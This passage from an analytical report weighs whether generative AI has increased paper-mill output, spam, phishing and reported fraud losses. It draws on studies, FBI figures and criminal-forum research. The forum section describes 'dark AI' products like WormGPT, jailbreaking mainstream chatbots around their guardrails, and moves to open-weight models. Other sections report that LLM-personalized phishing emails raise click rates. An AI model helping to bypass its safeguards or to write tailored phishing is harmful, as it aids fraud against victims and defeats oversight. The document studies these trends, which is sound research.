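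But the editors' own publications are harder to explain away. Of the 45 editors, 25 had themselves written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group, who served between 2020 and 2023 and worked in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal later retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted, citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues found similar anomalies among editors at ten journals of the publisher Hindawi. They could not tell whether the editors worked with commercial mills or only did favors for colleagues.

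The researchers also used reused images as evidence. When two papers about different experiments contain the same picture, at least one misreports what happened. The researchers linked 2,213 articles through 4,188 such duplications. The articles formed clusters, and those within a cluster tended to come from the same few publishers at around the same time. This is what one would expect if mills make papers in batches from a stock of images and place each batch where they have a cooperative editor. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these articles.

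Mills also need new journals as old ones become useless. When Scopus or Web of Science drops a journal, papers in it may stop counting toward a promotion, so customers no longer want them. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to track ARDA, an organization that lists journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 Scopus journals ARDA offered in 2020, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and later replaced them with others.

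Seventeen of the 188 journals that ARDA has offered over the years are probably hijacked, meaning that a mill has taken over a once legitimate journal. Some of the 188 publish almost anything, including one about HIV/AIDS care that published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

A chatbot does not give a newcomer a list of 86 cooperative journals. An established mill can use one agreement with an editor for hundreds of customers, so this part of the trade should favor large operators, as reputation does in criminal markets. This advantage is limited because an editor who accepts too many bad papers eventually stands out in a test like the one Richardson and colleagues ran.

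### Growth that began before ChatGPT

Richardson and colleagues also compiled a list of 32,786 papers that experts suspected of coming from mills. The number of these papers published each year was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase sixteenfold in six years, while the whole literature would grow by about a third. Retractions were doubling every 3.3 years, so journals were falling further behind.

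ChatGPT can't have caused this trend, because it came out in November 2022 and Richardson and colleagues calculated the trend from papers published up to about 2020, then projected it forward. In their image network, 79% of the articles date from 2016 to 2020. Mills already had cheap ways to produce text, such as reusing templates and running other people's work through paraphrasing software. The software produces odd wording that researchers call "tortured phrases".

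The 1.5-year figure is based only on papers that somebody noticed, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect more searching rather than more fraud. Either way, mills were selling large numbers of papers before chatbots could write them.

Retractions were also concentrated in certain fields. Journals retracted up to about 4% of papers on cancer and microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes), compared with about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Corrections of ordinary errors were about equally common in both fields, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference.

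### Formulaic papers from open data

The number of papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a public health survey, rose sharply after 2021. Its staff interview and examine around 10,000 Americans in each two-year round, and anyone can download the results. A researcher can pick one characteristic, such as vitamin D level, and one condition, such as depression, and report that the two are associated.

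A paper like this needs no fabricated data, so checks for faked images or invented patients will not catch it. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025) points out that a respected dataset gives such a paper instant credibility. The paper is a forgery only if the named authors did not do the work, and otherwise it may just be poor research.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that linked a single factor to a condition in this way. An average of about four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

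Many of the findings are probably wrong. Medical researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated pairs of variables will therefore find about 50 "significant" links. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a different factor to depression and applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. Only 13 of the links remained significant.

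The growth in these papers only partly matches the timing of ChatGPT's release. The study's totals imply that 11 of them came out in 2021 and that the number tripled in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. The number rose to about two and a half times that in 2023, then more than doubled again in the first nine months of 2024. Free software packages that download and analyze the survey data had been available since at least 2019. Eleven papers are too few to establish a trend, but the figures show no obvious jump when ChatGPT arrived. AI may have sustained growth that would otherwise have leveled off.

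Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, counted near-duplicates, meaning papers that examined the same factor and condition in the same survey. They found three from 2021, 12 from 2022 and 198 from 2024. Six papers in one year reported the same link between a diet and lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease. The total number of papers using the survey only doubled between 2022 and 2024. Near-duplicates had already quadrupled between 2021 and 2022, before the surge that Maupin and colleagues connect with ChatGPT's release, and they grew at about the same yearly rate afterwards.

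Maupin and colleagues have better evidence of what AI can do for a mill. They asked chatbots to reword published papers, changed the numbers to suit a slightly different group of survey participants, and corrected the errors by hand. Each paper took about two hours. They ran three through iThenticate, a leading plagiarism detector, and no source matched more than 5% of the text, the level at which editors would normally start to worry. They did not submit the papers to a journal, and they doubt that these versions would get past a careful editor. But the test does show that a mill can now sell essentially the same paper several times at little cost.

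In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked beyond NHANES and attributed the growth in papers from open health data partly to AI-assisted work. They examined 36 datasets, according to GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). For each dataset, they compared the actual number of papers with a forecast of how many there would have been if the trend before 2023 had continued. This is a good way to detect a change, but it cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes at the same time, such as better analysis software or stronger pressure to publish.

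### Mills or individual authors?

The formulaic papers could have come from a mill working in bulk or from thousands of researchers working separately with a chatbot and the same free software. Suchak and colleagues decline to attribute individual papers to mills. Maupin and colleagues concede that they cannot settle the question from manuscripts alone, but they see "no other plausible explanation" for the surge in near-duplicates than authors buying papers from the same source.

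Coincidence may explain more of the surge than Maupin and colleagues allow. They searched for 217 factors and 162 conditions, which makes about 35,000 possible pairs, and found 3,465 papers on these subjects. If each author had picked a pair independently and at random, about 325 of the papers would have shared a pair with at least one other. Maupin and colleagues counted 411, after excluding studies of special groups such as cancer survivors. Researchers also favor popular topics, which makes coincidences more common. Doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of coincidental matches.

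The lead authors' location is equally ambiguous as evidence of paper mills. Only two of the 25 papers that Suchak and colleagues found from 2014 to 2020 had a lead author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Mills have many customers among Chinese doctors, but doctors who don't use mills face the same pressure to publish and can share a recipe with colleagues.

Ghostwriting does not always involve a company. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write one for them, or writing one for someone else. This may include both paid work for a mill and favors between friends.

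Other evidence could separate the two explanations better.

| Evidence | What would suggest a mill | What would suggest individual authors |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | The paper's title was on sale before publication | Few titles match any offer |
| Authors | They share no field or workplace, or join after acceptance | They work together and have studied the subject before |
| Submission records | One email address appears behind many supposedly separate authors | Each group uses its own accounts |
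| Mistakes | Unrelated authors make the same unusual error | Errors differ from group to group |

Matching titles to advertisements, as Abalkina did, would be the most direct test, but mills also sell privately, so a paper without a matching advertisement could still have come from one. Shared mistakes are also imperfect evidence, since two honest groups could copy the same faulty code from the internet. Outsiders cannot see journals' submission records. Maupin and colleagues suggest that publishers cooperate on a register of submissions, which could expose a mill sending similar papers to several of them at once.

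These papers probably come from both mills and individuals. Mills were already large and had good reason to adopt a new product that was easy to make, but a doctor with a laptop can also make it easily at home. Nothing published so far shows what share each produces.

### Making each attempt cost more

Generative AI can improve a paper mill's chance of getting a paper accepted by letting it submit the paper more times. If a weak paper has a 10% chance at each journal, submitting it to ten journals gives it a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. Journals forbid authors from submitting the same paper to several journals at once, but a mill that can reword a paper in two hours can break this rule with much less risk of discovery. Maupin and colleagues therefore regard publishers' capacity to review and accept papers as the only remaining limit on how many a mill can produce from public data.

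That capacity is already strained. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts were overwhelming some journals' procedures. Because each formulaic paper can look acceptable when read alone, publishers have begun to restrict the whole category. Maupin and colleagues cite new policies on health datasets at PLOS and at Frontiers, which published 29% of the near-duplicates they found. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, issued in 2025, are also meant to keep out mill products and duplicates. Some of the unwanted papers may have gone to other journals.

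Suchak and colleagues also recommend an earlier check, when researchers obtain the data. NHANES would require an application number, as the health database UK Biobank does, and authors would quote it in their papers. Someone who had registered one question and then published on 20 others would be easy to spot. Applying would take honest researchers some time, but a mill would need a new application for every paper.

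Preprint servers, which host papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review, have less protection because they check submissions only lightly. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload, according to its director (Cohen 2026). Its *Moderation Policy* excludes mass-produced AI papers and notes that they are often meant to create fictional identities or inflate citation counts. A preprint may be enough for those purposes.

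arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, she writes, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. On October 1, 2026, arXiv replaced that natural limit with a rule. Each submitter may now send two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation.

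Earlier measures, described by 404 Media reporter Gault (2026), had not stopped the growth. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. A researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the bans on a large scale, since staff would still have to find the offending papers.

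A limit on submissions per person is much easier to enforce, because software can count them without judging their quality. It also suits the problem arXiv's moderators describe, in which a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of time.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit. This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the limit failed, because the total might have been higher without it. The mix of papers may also have improved if the most prolific submitters sent fewer.

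The rule leaves plenty of room for submissions to grow. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of a large team can take turns. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's total. The limit would barely affect a paper mill if each of its customers submitted under their own name.

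The limit also affects legitimate researchers whom AI has made faster. Avasthi (2026), who objects to the rule, argues that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Rejected papers count toward the limit of two, which discourages careless submissions but also penalizes authors whose good papers are rejected by mistake. Her complaint is fair, but a server that relies on volunteers has to ration their time somehow, and without the limit everyone would have waited days or weeks longer.

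### Essays, preprints and journal articles

When people need little more than text, AI has let them write it themselves instead of buying it, or produce much more of it. Students stopped ordering essays, and submissions to arXiv doubled in two years. Most arXiv authors are not committing fraud, but output can rise this quickly wherever writing takes less work and the checks are light.

Journal articles have not followed the same path so far. Years after chatbots made writing almost free, mills still advertise first authorship for hundreds of dollars, and they offer a place in a journal that the customer's employer will recognize. This supports the view that acceptance was the scarce part. Some mills may still fail, because a doctor who can write a formulaic paper over a weekend and get it into an ordinary journal doesn't need a broker.

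If such customers are leaving, the price of a place in journals that accept formulaic papers should fall toward zero, while places that depend on a cooperative editor should keep their value. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina found that prices fluctuated considerably over time. Tracking prices separately for these two kinds of journal would show what customers are still paying for.

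## Does cheaper text mean more fraud? Spam and reported losses

Spam is a hard test for the idea that cheap text leads to more fraud, because spam text cost almost nothing long before generative AI. A spammer wrote a message once and sent it to millions of people. Profit depended on how many copies got past the filters, how many recipients responded, and how much each response brought in.

### One sale in 12.5 million emails

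Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how people responded to spam from inside Storm, a botnet that sent it. Storm's operators passed instructions to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the advertised site. The copies could not take card details, so the researchers counted attempts to buy as sales.

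About 348 million of the altered emails advertised an online pharmacy, and they led to about 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million emails. With so few sales, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9 million to one in 19 million. Scaling up from the sample, which was about 1.5% of Storm's output, gives revenue of roughly $3.5 million a year. An IBM employee had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day", but even $2 million a day would be about 200 times that estimate.

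Spammers could hire someone to send their messages for under $80 per million. At $80, it cost $1,000 in messages to find one buyer. Pharmacies paid spammers a commission of about 40% to 50%, so the buyer had to spend at least $2,000 for the spammer to break even. Few people spend that much at an unknown online pharmacy, so whoever ran the campaign probably had much cheaper delivery, perhaps because they controlled the botnet themselves.

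Writing the advertisement added little to the cost of the spam campaign. If the spammer paid someone $100 to write it, and sending it 348 million times at $80 per million cost about $27,800, free text would have saved less than half of one percent of the total.

Better text could still help by getting more messages delivered or persuading more people to buy. If it doubled the number of buyers, the delivery cost per sale would fall from $1,000 to $500. But spammers had already automated part of this work 14 years before ChatGPT. Filters look for repeated wording, so Storm made each message different by filling its templates with words from lists.

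### Crude emails that put off doubters

Many scams need a conversation after the first email, so a reply from someone who will never pay wastes the scammer's time. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) starts from this problem and compares such replies to the false alarms of a medical test or a spam filter. A scammer can't tell who is gullible, but an absurd story about a West African fortune makes almost everyone else ignore the email, so the people who answer are the ones most worth the scammer's time.

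An invented example shows how this works and how an LLM could change it. A scammer sends a million emails, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible email | Crude email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Revenue | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to handle | $0 | $14,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to handle | $19,000 | $15,900 |

When a person handles the replies at $20 each, a crude scam email is much more profitable than a plausible one, even though it puts off two people who would have paid. If an LLM handles each reply for $1, the plausible email is more profitable, and it also catches those two victims.

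Herley also shows that when few people would fall for a scam, a scammer can profitably attack only a small fraction of those who would. If each reply costs the scammer $20, he breaks even only if at least one in 100 people who answer pays. At $1, one in 2,000 is enough. Cheaper conversation could therefore increase fraud by making it profitable to approach groups in which hardly anyone falls for a scam.

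However, some doubters also report the scammer's account. If one doubter in 20 got an $80 account closed, each doubter would cost the scammer another $4 on average. In the example, the crude email would then be slightly more profitable again, at about $15,500 against $15,000. Scammers with scarce accounts may therefore have reason to keep sending crude emails even when an LLM handles the replies.

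Herley's argument does not apply to phishing pages that collect passwords automatically. Nobody has to talk to the visitors, so a phisher gains nothing by deterring skeptical ones and can use AI to correct the spelling with no drawback.

### How much spam AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured how far criminals have adopted AI for email. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted or malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

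Nobody can be sure whether a person or an LLM wrote a particular email, but people almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of those as AI-written, it should wrongly flag about 1% of newer human-written emails too, which is far too few to explain a large increase in flagged emails. This assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. Some may have picked up phrases from chatbots, which would make the estimated share of AI-written emails too high. AI text that the detector misses would make the estimate too low.

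By April 2025, AI had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money. The lower figure makes sense because someone who writes a few careful emails to a finance director saves little by automating them.

AI seems to have changed the wording of spam more than the method. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones, but put about as much pressure on the reader. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which worked best, but they may equally have been varying the text to avoid filters, as Storm's templates did.

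The 51% is a share of detected emails, so it could have risen without any increase in the total if AI only replaced human work. The same applies to the share of AI-generated receipts among false expense claims. The 51% also doesn't measure how many spammers use AI, since one large operation could account for many of the messages.

The sample also leaves out emails that Barracuda's filters missed, which could include the best AI-written ones. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the study would largely miss new spam in languages that the senders could not write before.

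Security companies have published higher figures. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on LLM phishing, cites an estimate by the training company KnowBe4 that 82% of phishing emails involve LLMs. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports that the security company Kaseya put the figure at 83%, based on other companies' research. Both companies sell protection against phishing. Hao and colleagues' estimate is more reliable because they checked their detectors against emails that AI could not have written.

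### Phishing is still below its 2023 peak

If cheap text had greatly increased phishing, counts of attacks should have risen since 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the phishing sites that its members and the public report. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists 425,808 phishing sites for June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. The total for that month was 597,789, about 40% higher, when ChatGPT was only five months old.

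These are counts of sites, and one site can receive visitors from any number of emails. The association also counts distinct subject lines among phishing emails, but this number is erratic. It fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second. Some of the swing may come from email systems that stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to the association. Neither series shows the steady growth we would expect if the price of text had been limiting phishing.

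A single gang can also substantially change the totals. BEC attempts that asked for a wire transfer rose 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to data the security company Fortra supplied to APWG. Fortra attributes much of the increase to Scripted Sparrow, a gang based in Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, along with a forged email exchange in which the victim's boss appears to discuss them.

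Any LLM could write those emails, but Scripted Sparrow also controls a vast network of mule accounts, mostly at American banks, which an LLM cannot give a newcomer. The case fits the view that large organizations gain most from AI, though APWG does not report whether the gang uses it.

### More clicks

AI could also increase fraud by making each email more persuasive. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of the university's security training. Some received a generic phishing email. For others, software searched the web for the person's email address and read the first five results. LLMs then summarized these and wrote an email tailored to that person.

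About 3.9% of people clicked the link in a generic email, 10.0% in an email that LLMs had personalized, and 24.2% in one that a human had personalized. The personalized AI emails had a similar advantage over generic emails written by a person and those written by an LLM. Fluent AI writing therefore seems to have added little by itself, and most of the gain seems to have come from knowing something about the recipient.

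*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It compared real spear-phishing emails, which target a particular person, with emails that AI wrote using people's social media posts. Emails from three AI models scored between 75% and 92% for personalization, while the real ones scored 8.6%. The study attributes the difference mainly to the social media information. But LLMs did the scoring, so the results show how personal the emails looked to the models, not how many people they would fool.

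The human-written emails in the university experiment worked better but would cost far more to produce. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalizing an email with AI at about $0.03, or $0.30 per click. A person who earned $12 an hour and spent ten minutes on each email would cost $2 per email and about $8 per click. An attacker with a long list of targets would therefore choose AI.

At $0.03 each, a million personalized emails would cost $30,000, hundreds of times what spammers paid to have a million messages sent in 2008. AI is therefore more likely to extend personalized attacks to people who weren't worth the time it took to write to them by hand than to make all spam personalized. Personalization also requires information about the target, and the search found usable public information on only 3,310 people, fewer than half of those it covered.

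The models in this experiment ran on the researchers' own computers without special tuning, so better ones might catch up with human writers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), emails from human experts and from a fully automated system each achieved a 54% click rate, and AI emails with some human help reached 56%. The paper also uses an economic model to estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but nobody in its experiment lost money.

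### From a click to a theft

A click is an early step in a fraud, and people drop out at each later step. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) followed recipients further than most experiments do. It tested emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's organization. Of 684 people sent an LLM-written email, 452 opened it, 87 clicked the link and 35 entered data. Human-written emails had similar results overall.

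We can use these rates to estimate what the university's higher click rate would be worth to a thief. Suppose he targets 10,000 people, 40% of those who click also enter a password, and he has 50 mule accounts that he can use once each.

| | Generic email | AI-personalized email |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 390 | 1,000 |
| Passwords | 156 | 400 |
| Thefts he can cash out | 50 | 50 |

The fraudster gets more than twice as many passwords but completes the same number of thefts, though he can choose richer victims. If he had 500 mule accounts, thefts would rise in line with clicks.

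A fraud can fail even after the victim sends the money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes a city government in Oregon that wired over $6 million to criminals in April 2025 after an email fooled its staff. The criminals had reused an account that received a payment from another victim of business email compromise (BEC) in March, and investigators had already had it frozen. The receiving bank warned the city's bank, which issued a recall for the transfer. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had received instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

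### Losses were rising faster before ChatGPT

Losses reported to the FBI have doubled since 2022, but they were growing faster before that. If AI had led to more completed frauds, growth should have sped up.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
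| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In dollars, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest in the table, at over $4 billion each. The series therefore gives some support to both readings, but it shows no clear break when ChatGPT appeared. The totals also differ by agency. Sundriyal and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission figure of $12.5 billion for consumer losses in 2024, about $4 billion below the FBI's total for the same year.

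Different kinds of fraud moved in different directions between 2023 and 2025.

| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses | Change in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $4,570 million | $8,649 million | +89% | +84% |
| BEC | $2,947 million | $3,047 million | +3% | +15% |
| Fake technical support | $925 million | $2,135 million | +131% | +27% |
| Romance and similar scams | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | +30% |
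| Posing as the government | $394 million | $798 million | +102% | +128% |
| Phishing | $19 million | $216 million | more than elevenfold | −36% |
| Hijacked phone numbers | $49 million | $17 million | −64% | −10% |

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the total increase. Losses in some categories fell between 2024 and 2025, by 36% for goods or payments that never arrived and by about 10% for stolen personal data.

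The BEC row is the most informative about whether cheaper text increases fraud, because the crime depends on a convincing email and AI was already writing a noticeable share of those emails in 2025. BEC losses rose by only 3% in two years, so better-written emails did not cause a surge. AI may still have kept losses from falling, if companies became better at checking payment requests over the same period.

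Other forms of AI could change that. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Asaf Cidon, one of Hao's co-authors, expected BEC to become much more effective once criminals widely adopted cheap voice cloning. BEC losses rose 10% from 2024 to 2025, but that mostly made up for a fall the year before.

The phishing row is harder to interpret. People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 phishing complaints in 2023, less than 1% of the total, and 48,064 in 2025, about a quarter. Phishers are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years. A change in how people file complaints, or in how the FBI records them, more likely explains the increase, and it could have affected the reported losses as well.

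Causes other than AI could account for much of the growth elsewhere. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, or 54% of the total. Losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, which convert cash into cryptocurrency, rose 58% in a year to $389 million. When victims can send money more easily and banks have less chance to reverse the payment, losses can grow even if the scam messages stay the same.

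### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI also reported 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The bureau has no comparable figures for 2023 or 2024, so these figures cannot be used to measure growth.

Complaint data are also a poor measure of how much fraud uses AI, because they depend on what victims notice and report. Only 135 of 24,768 BEC complaints, about 0.5%, mentioned AI, yet Hao and colleagues found AI writing in 14% of BEC emails in April 2025. AI emails might succeed less often than others, but only a very large difference in success rates would explain that gap. More likely, most victims didn't realize that an LLM had written the email.

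The count may also be too high because it covers complaints "reporting AI-related information". That could include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake trading platform with "AI" in its name.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims lose far more than most, with or without AI, so the higher average does not mean that AI doubles what a scammer can take. Romance scam complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $30,000, compared with $40,000 for all romance scams.

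Victims reported losing $632 million to AI-related investment scams, out of more than $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall. The FBI takes the difference as proof that many victims don't realize AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the difference also includes losses from scams that used no AI, and the complaints don't show how much came from each.

Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency schemes. According to the FBI, scam compounds in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, and investment scammers often use AI to produce thousands of different conversations quickly. If AI is increasing these losses, it is probably by doing the work of keeping victims talking, since first messages were already cheap to send before AI.

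## Who adopts AI inside criminal groups? Forums and scam compounds

To learn which criminals use AI and what they use it for, researchers have studied open forums, where small operators trade tools and advice, and interviewed people who worked in scam compounds. Loss figures and email samples do not provide this information. Forum users got less out of AI than the early excitement suggested, while scam compounds were using it routinely by 2025.

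### Reading a hundred thousand threads

Hughes and colleagues studied how AI is used on underground forums, alongside the scenarios they called the Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts, for AI-related words and kept threads started between November 2022 and December 10, 2025. Many of the 97,895 threads they kept were barely about AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt".

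The qualitative sample contained 3,203 threads. The researchers drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that software had identified, and an LLM selected the other 2,603 as related to AI coding. The LLM's selections were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have made coding look like the main use of AI. Other uses were far more common in the random threads. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

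Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. They read 575 threads for this update, so their conclusions about 2026 are based on much less reading than those about earlier years.

### Dark AI

From 2023, sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, under names such as WormGPT. The products got a lot of press, and security companies used them to market their own services. Forum users begged for free access and speculated about what the tools might do. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned cybercrime from them or used them to build anything that worked. The apparent developers of one product conceded that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could do as well or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT (getting it to ignore the guardrails that make it refuse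 harmful requests).

Interest in dark AI declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of that year they were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, whose developers can't tighten the guardrails after download, but found them slower and less capable. Jailbreaks were still in demand in 2026 and had become more elaborate.

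Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make misuse difficult enough to hold back large-scale operations, even though a determined person can get around them. This is plausible because a business needs tools that keep working. A jailbreak that lasts five days may be enough for a curious user, but a fraudster who builds a service on it will have to rebuild the service every week.

### Coding help for people who can already code

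Forum users who could program said that chatbots saved them time on routine work, such as finding an error or writing a short script. Many of their success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies. Beginners had more trouble because they could not tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. Ready-made scripts were usually more useful to them than chatbots.

Coding assistants became common on the forums from January 2026, when users began adopting Claude in large numbers, as programmers in legal companies were also doing. Forum users mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and newcomers still complained that they got nothing usable out of it.

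Some people who did finish a project complained that they could not make money from it. Others reported that prices for software services were falling and that freelance work had disappeared. This is roughly what the free-entry model predicts when a skill becomes easy to acquire and the number of customers stays the same. Scammers also pretended to resell access to Claude.

These are self-reports, and people judge their own productivity badly. They also end in July 2026, and better tools may have helped beginners more since then. But better code would not help the people who had working software and no buyers.

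### More output for less money

Forum users adopted AI most readily in businesses they had already automated. One is search spam, in which people fill websites with cheap articles, push the sites up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. From 2024, users in this business complained of falling revenue. They blamed Google's AI summaries, which answer a question before anyone clicks, and people asking chatbots instead of searching.

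Many responded by using LLMs to produce more pages. If a page that used to earn $2 a month now earns $1, its owner needs twice as many pages to earn the same amount, and the extra pages compete for the same readers. They also had to edit the text themselves to keep Google from demoting it. People running similar schemes, such as selling AI-written e-books, often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

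Romance fraud followed a similar course. The forums host romance scammers as well as people who pose as women in paid sexual chats. Some used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to make better pictures and voice messages for fewer people. They reported that customers had grown suspicious of automated conversation. They also said that some of the lonely people they used to target were now talking to chatbots or paying performers on OnlyFans.

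Some therefore turned to personal service. In one exchange, a seller was working with a real woman, and another user advised advertising that she was real and charging more. A similar premium did little for Kenya's essay writers. Hughes and colleagues did not measure anyone's income, so the forum evidence shows only that complaints about falling returns were common.

It is also hard to tell from the amount of discussion whether a method works. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to success, since people stop asking for advice once a method works. Discussion of dark AI also declined, but they attribute that to failure. Both interpretations are reasonable because the researchers had read the threads, but they could not have distinguished success from failure by counting threads alone.

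The researchers argue more broadly that if AI were transforming cybercrime, the forums would be full of guides and add-on services for it. Sellers of such services need customers, so they have a reason to advertise even if successful fraudsters keep quiet. Up to the end of 2025, they found almost no discussion of AI agents for running servers, managing botnets or cashing out. In 2026 they found some, mostly about using agents for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts.

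### Counting mentions on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum where people discuss crime but do not trade directly. The data cover February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
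|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud technique | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution (discussion of banks) | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Cash-out and laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounted for 62% of all AI mentions. Products such as WormGPT came up 109 times in eight years of discussion. Sundriyal and colleagues report that AI has been adopted in the three early stages but barely used in the three later ones.

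Their own rates do not fit that divide very well. People discussing identity forgery, which counts as a late stage, mentioned AI as often as those discussing fraud technique and twice as often as those discussing stolen cards. The clearest difference is between hackers, who talk about AI a great deal, and everyone else.

Even so, execution and cash-out seem to lag. Outside the hacking community, about one post or comment in 730 mentioned AI. At that rate, these two stages would have had about 24 mentions in total, but they had only eight. Sundriyal and colleagues report that AI first came up in these stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that such delays could give investigators early warning. But with so few mentions, a single earlier comment could have made either delay much shorter.

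Mentioning AI is also different from using it. The count includes anyone who asks whether a chatbot can write malware, but misses a launderer who translates his messages with one and never says so. Hackers may simply enjoy talking about software more than launderers do.

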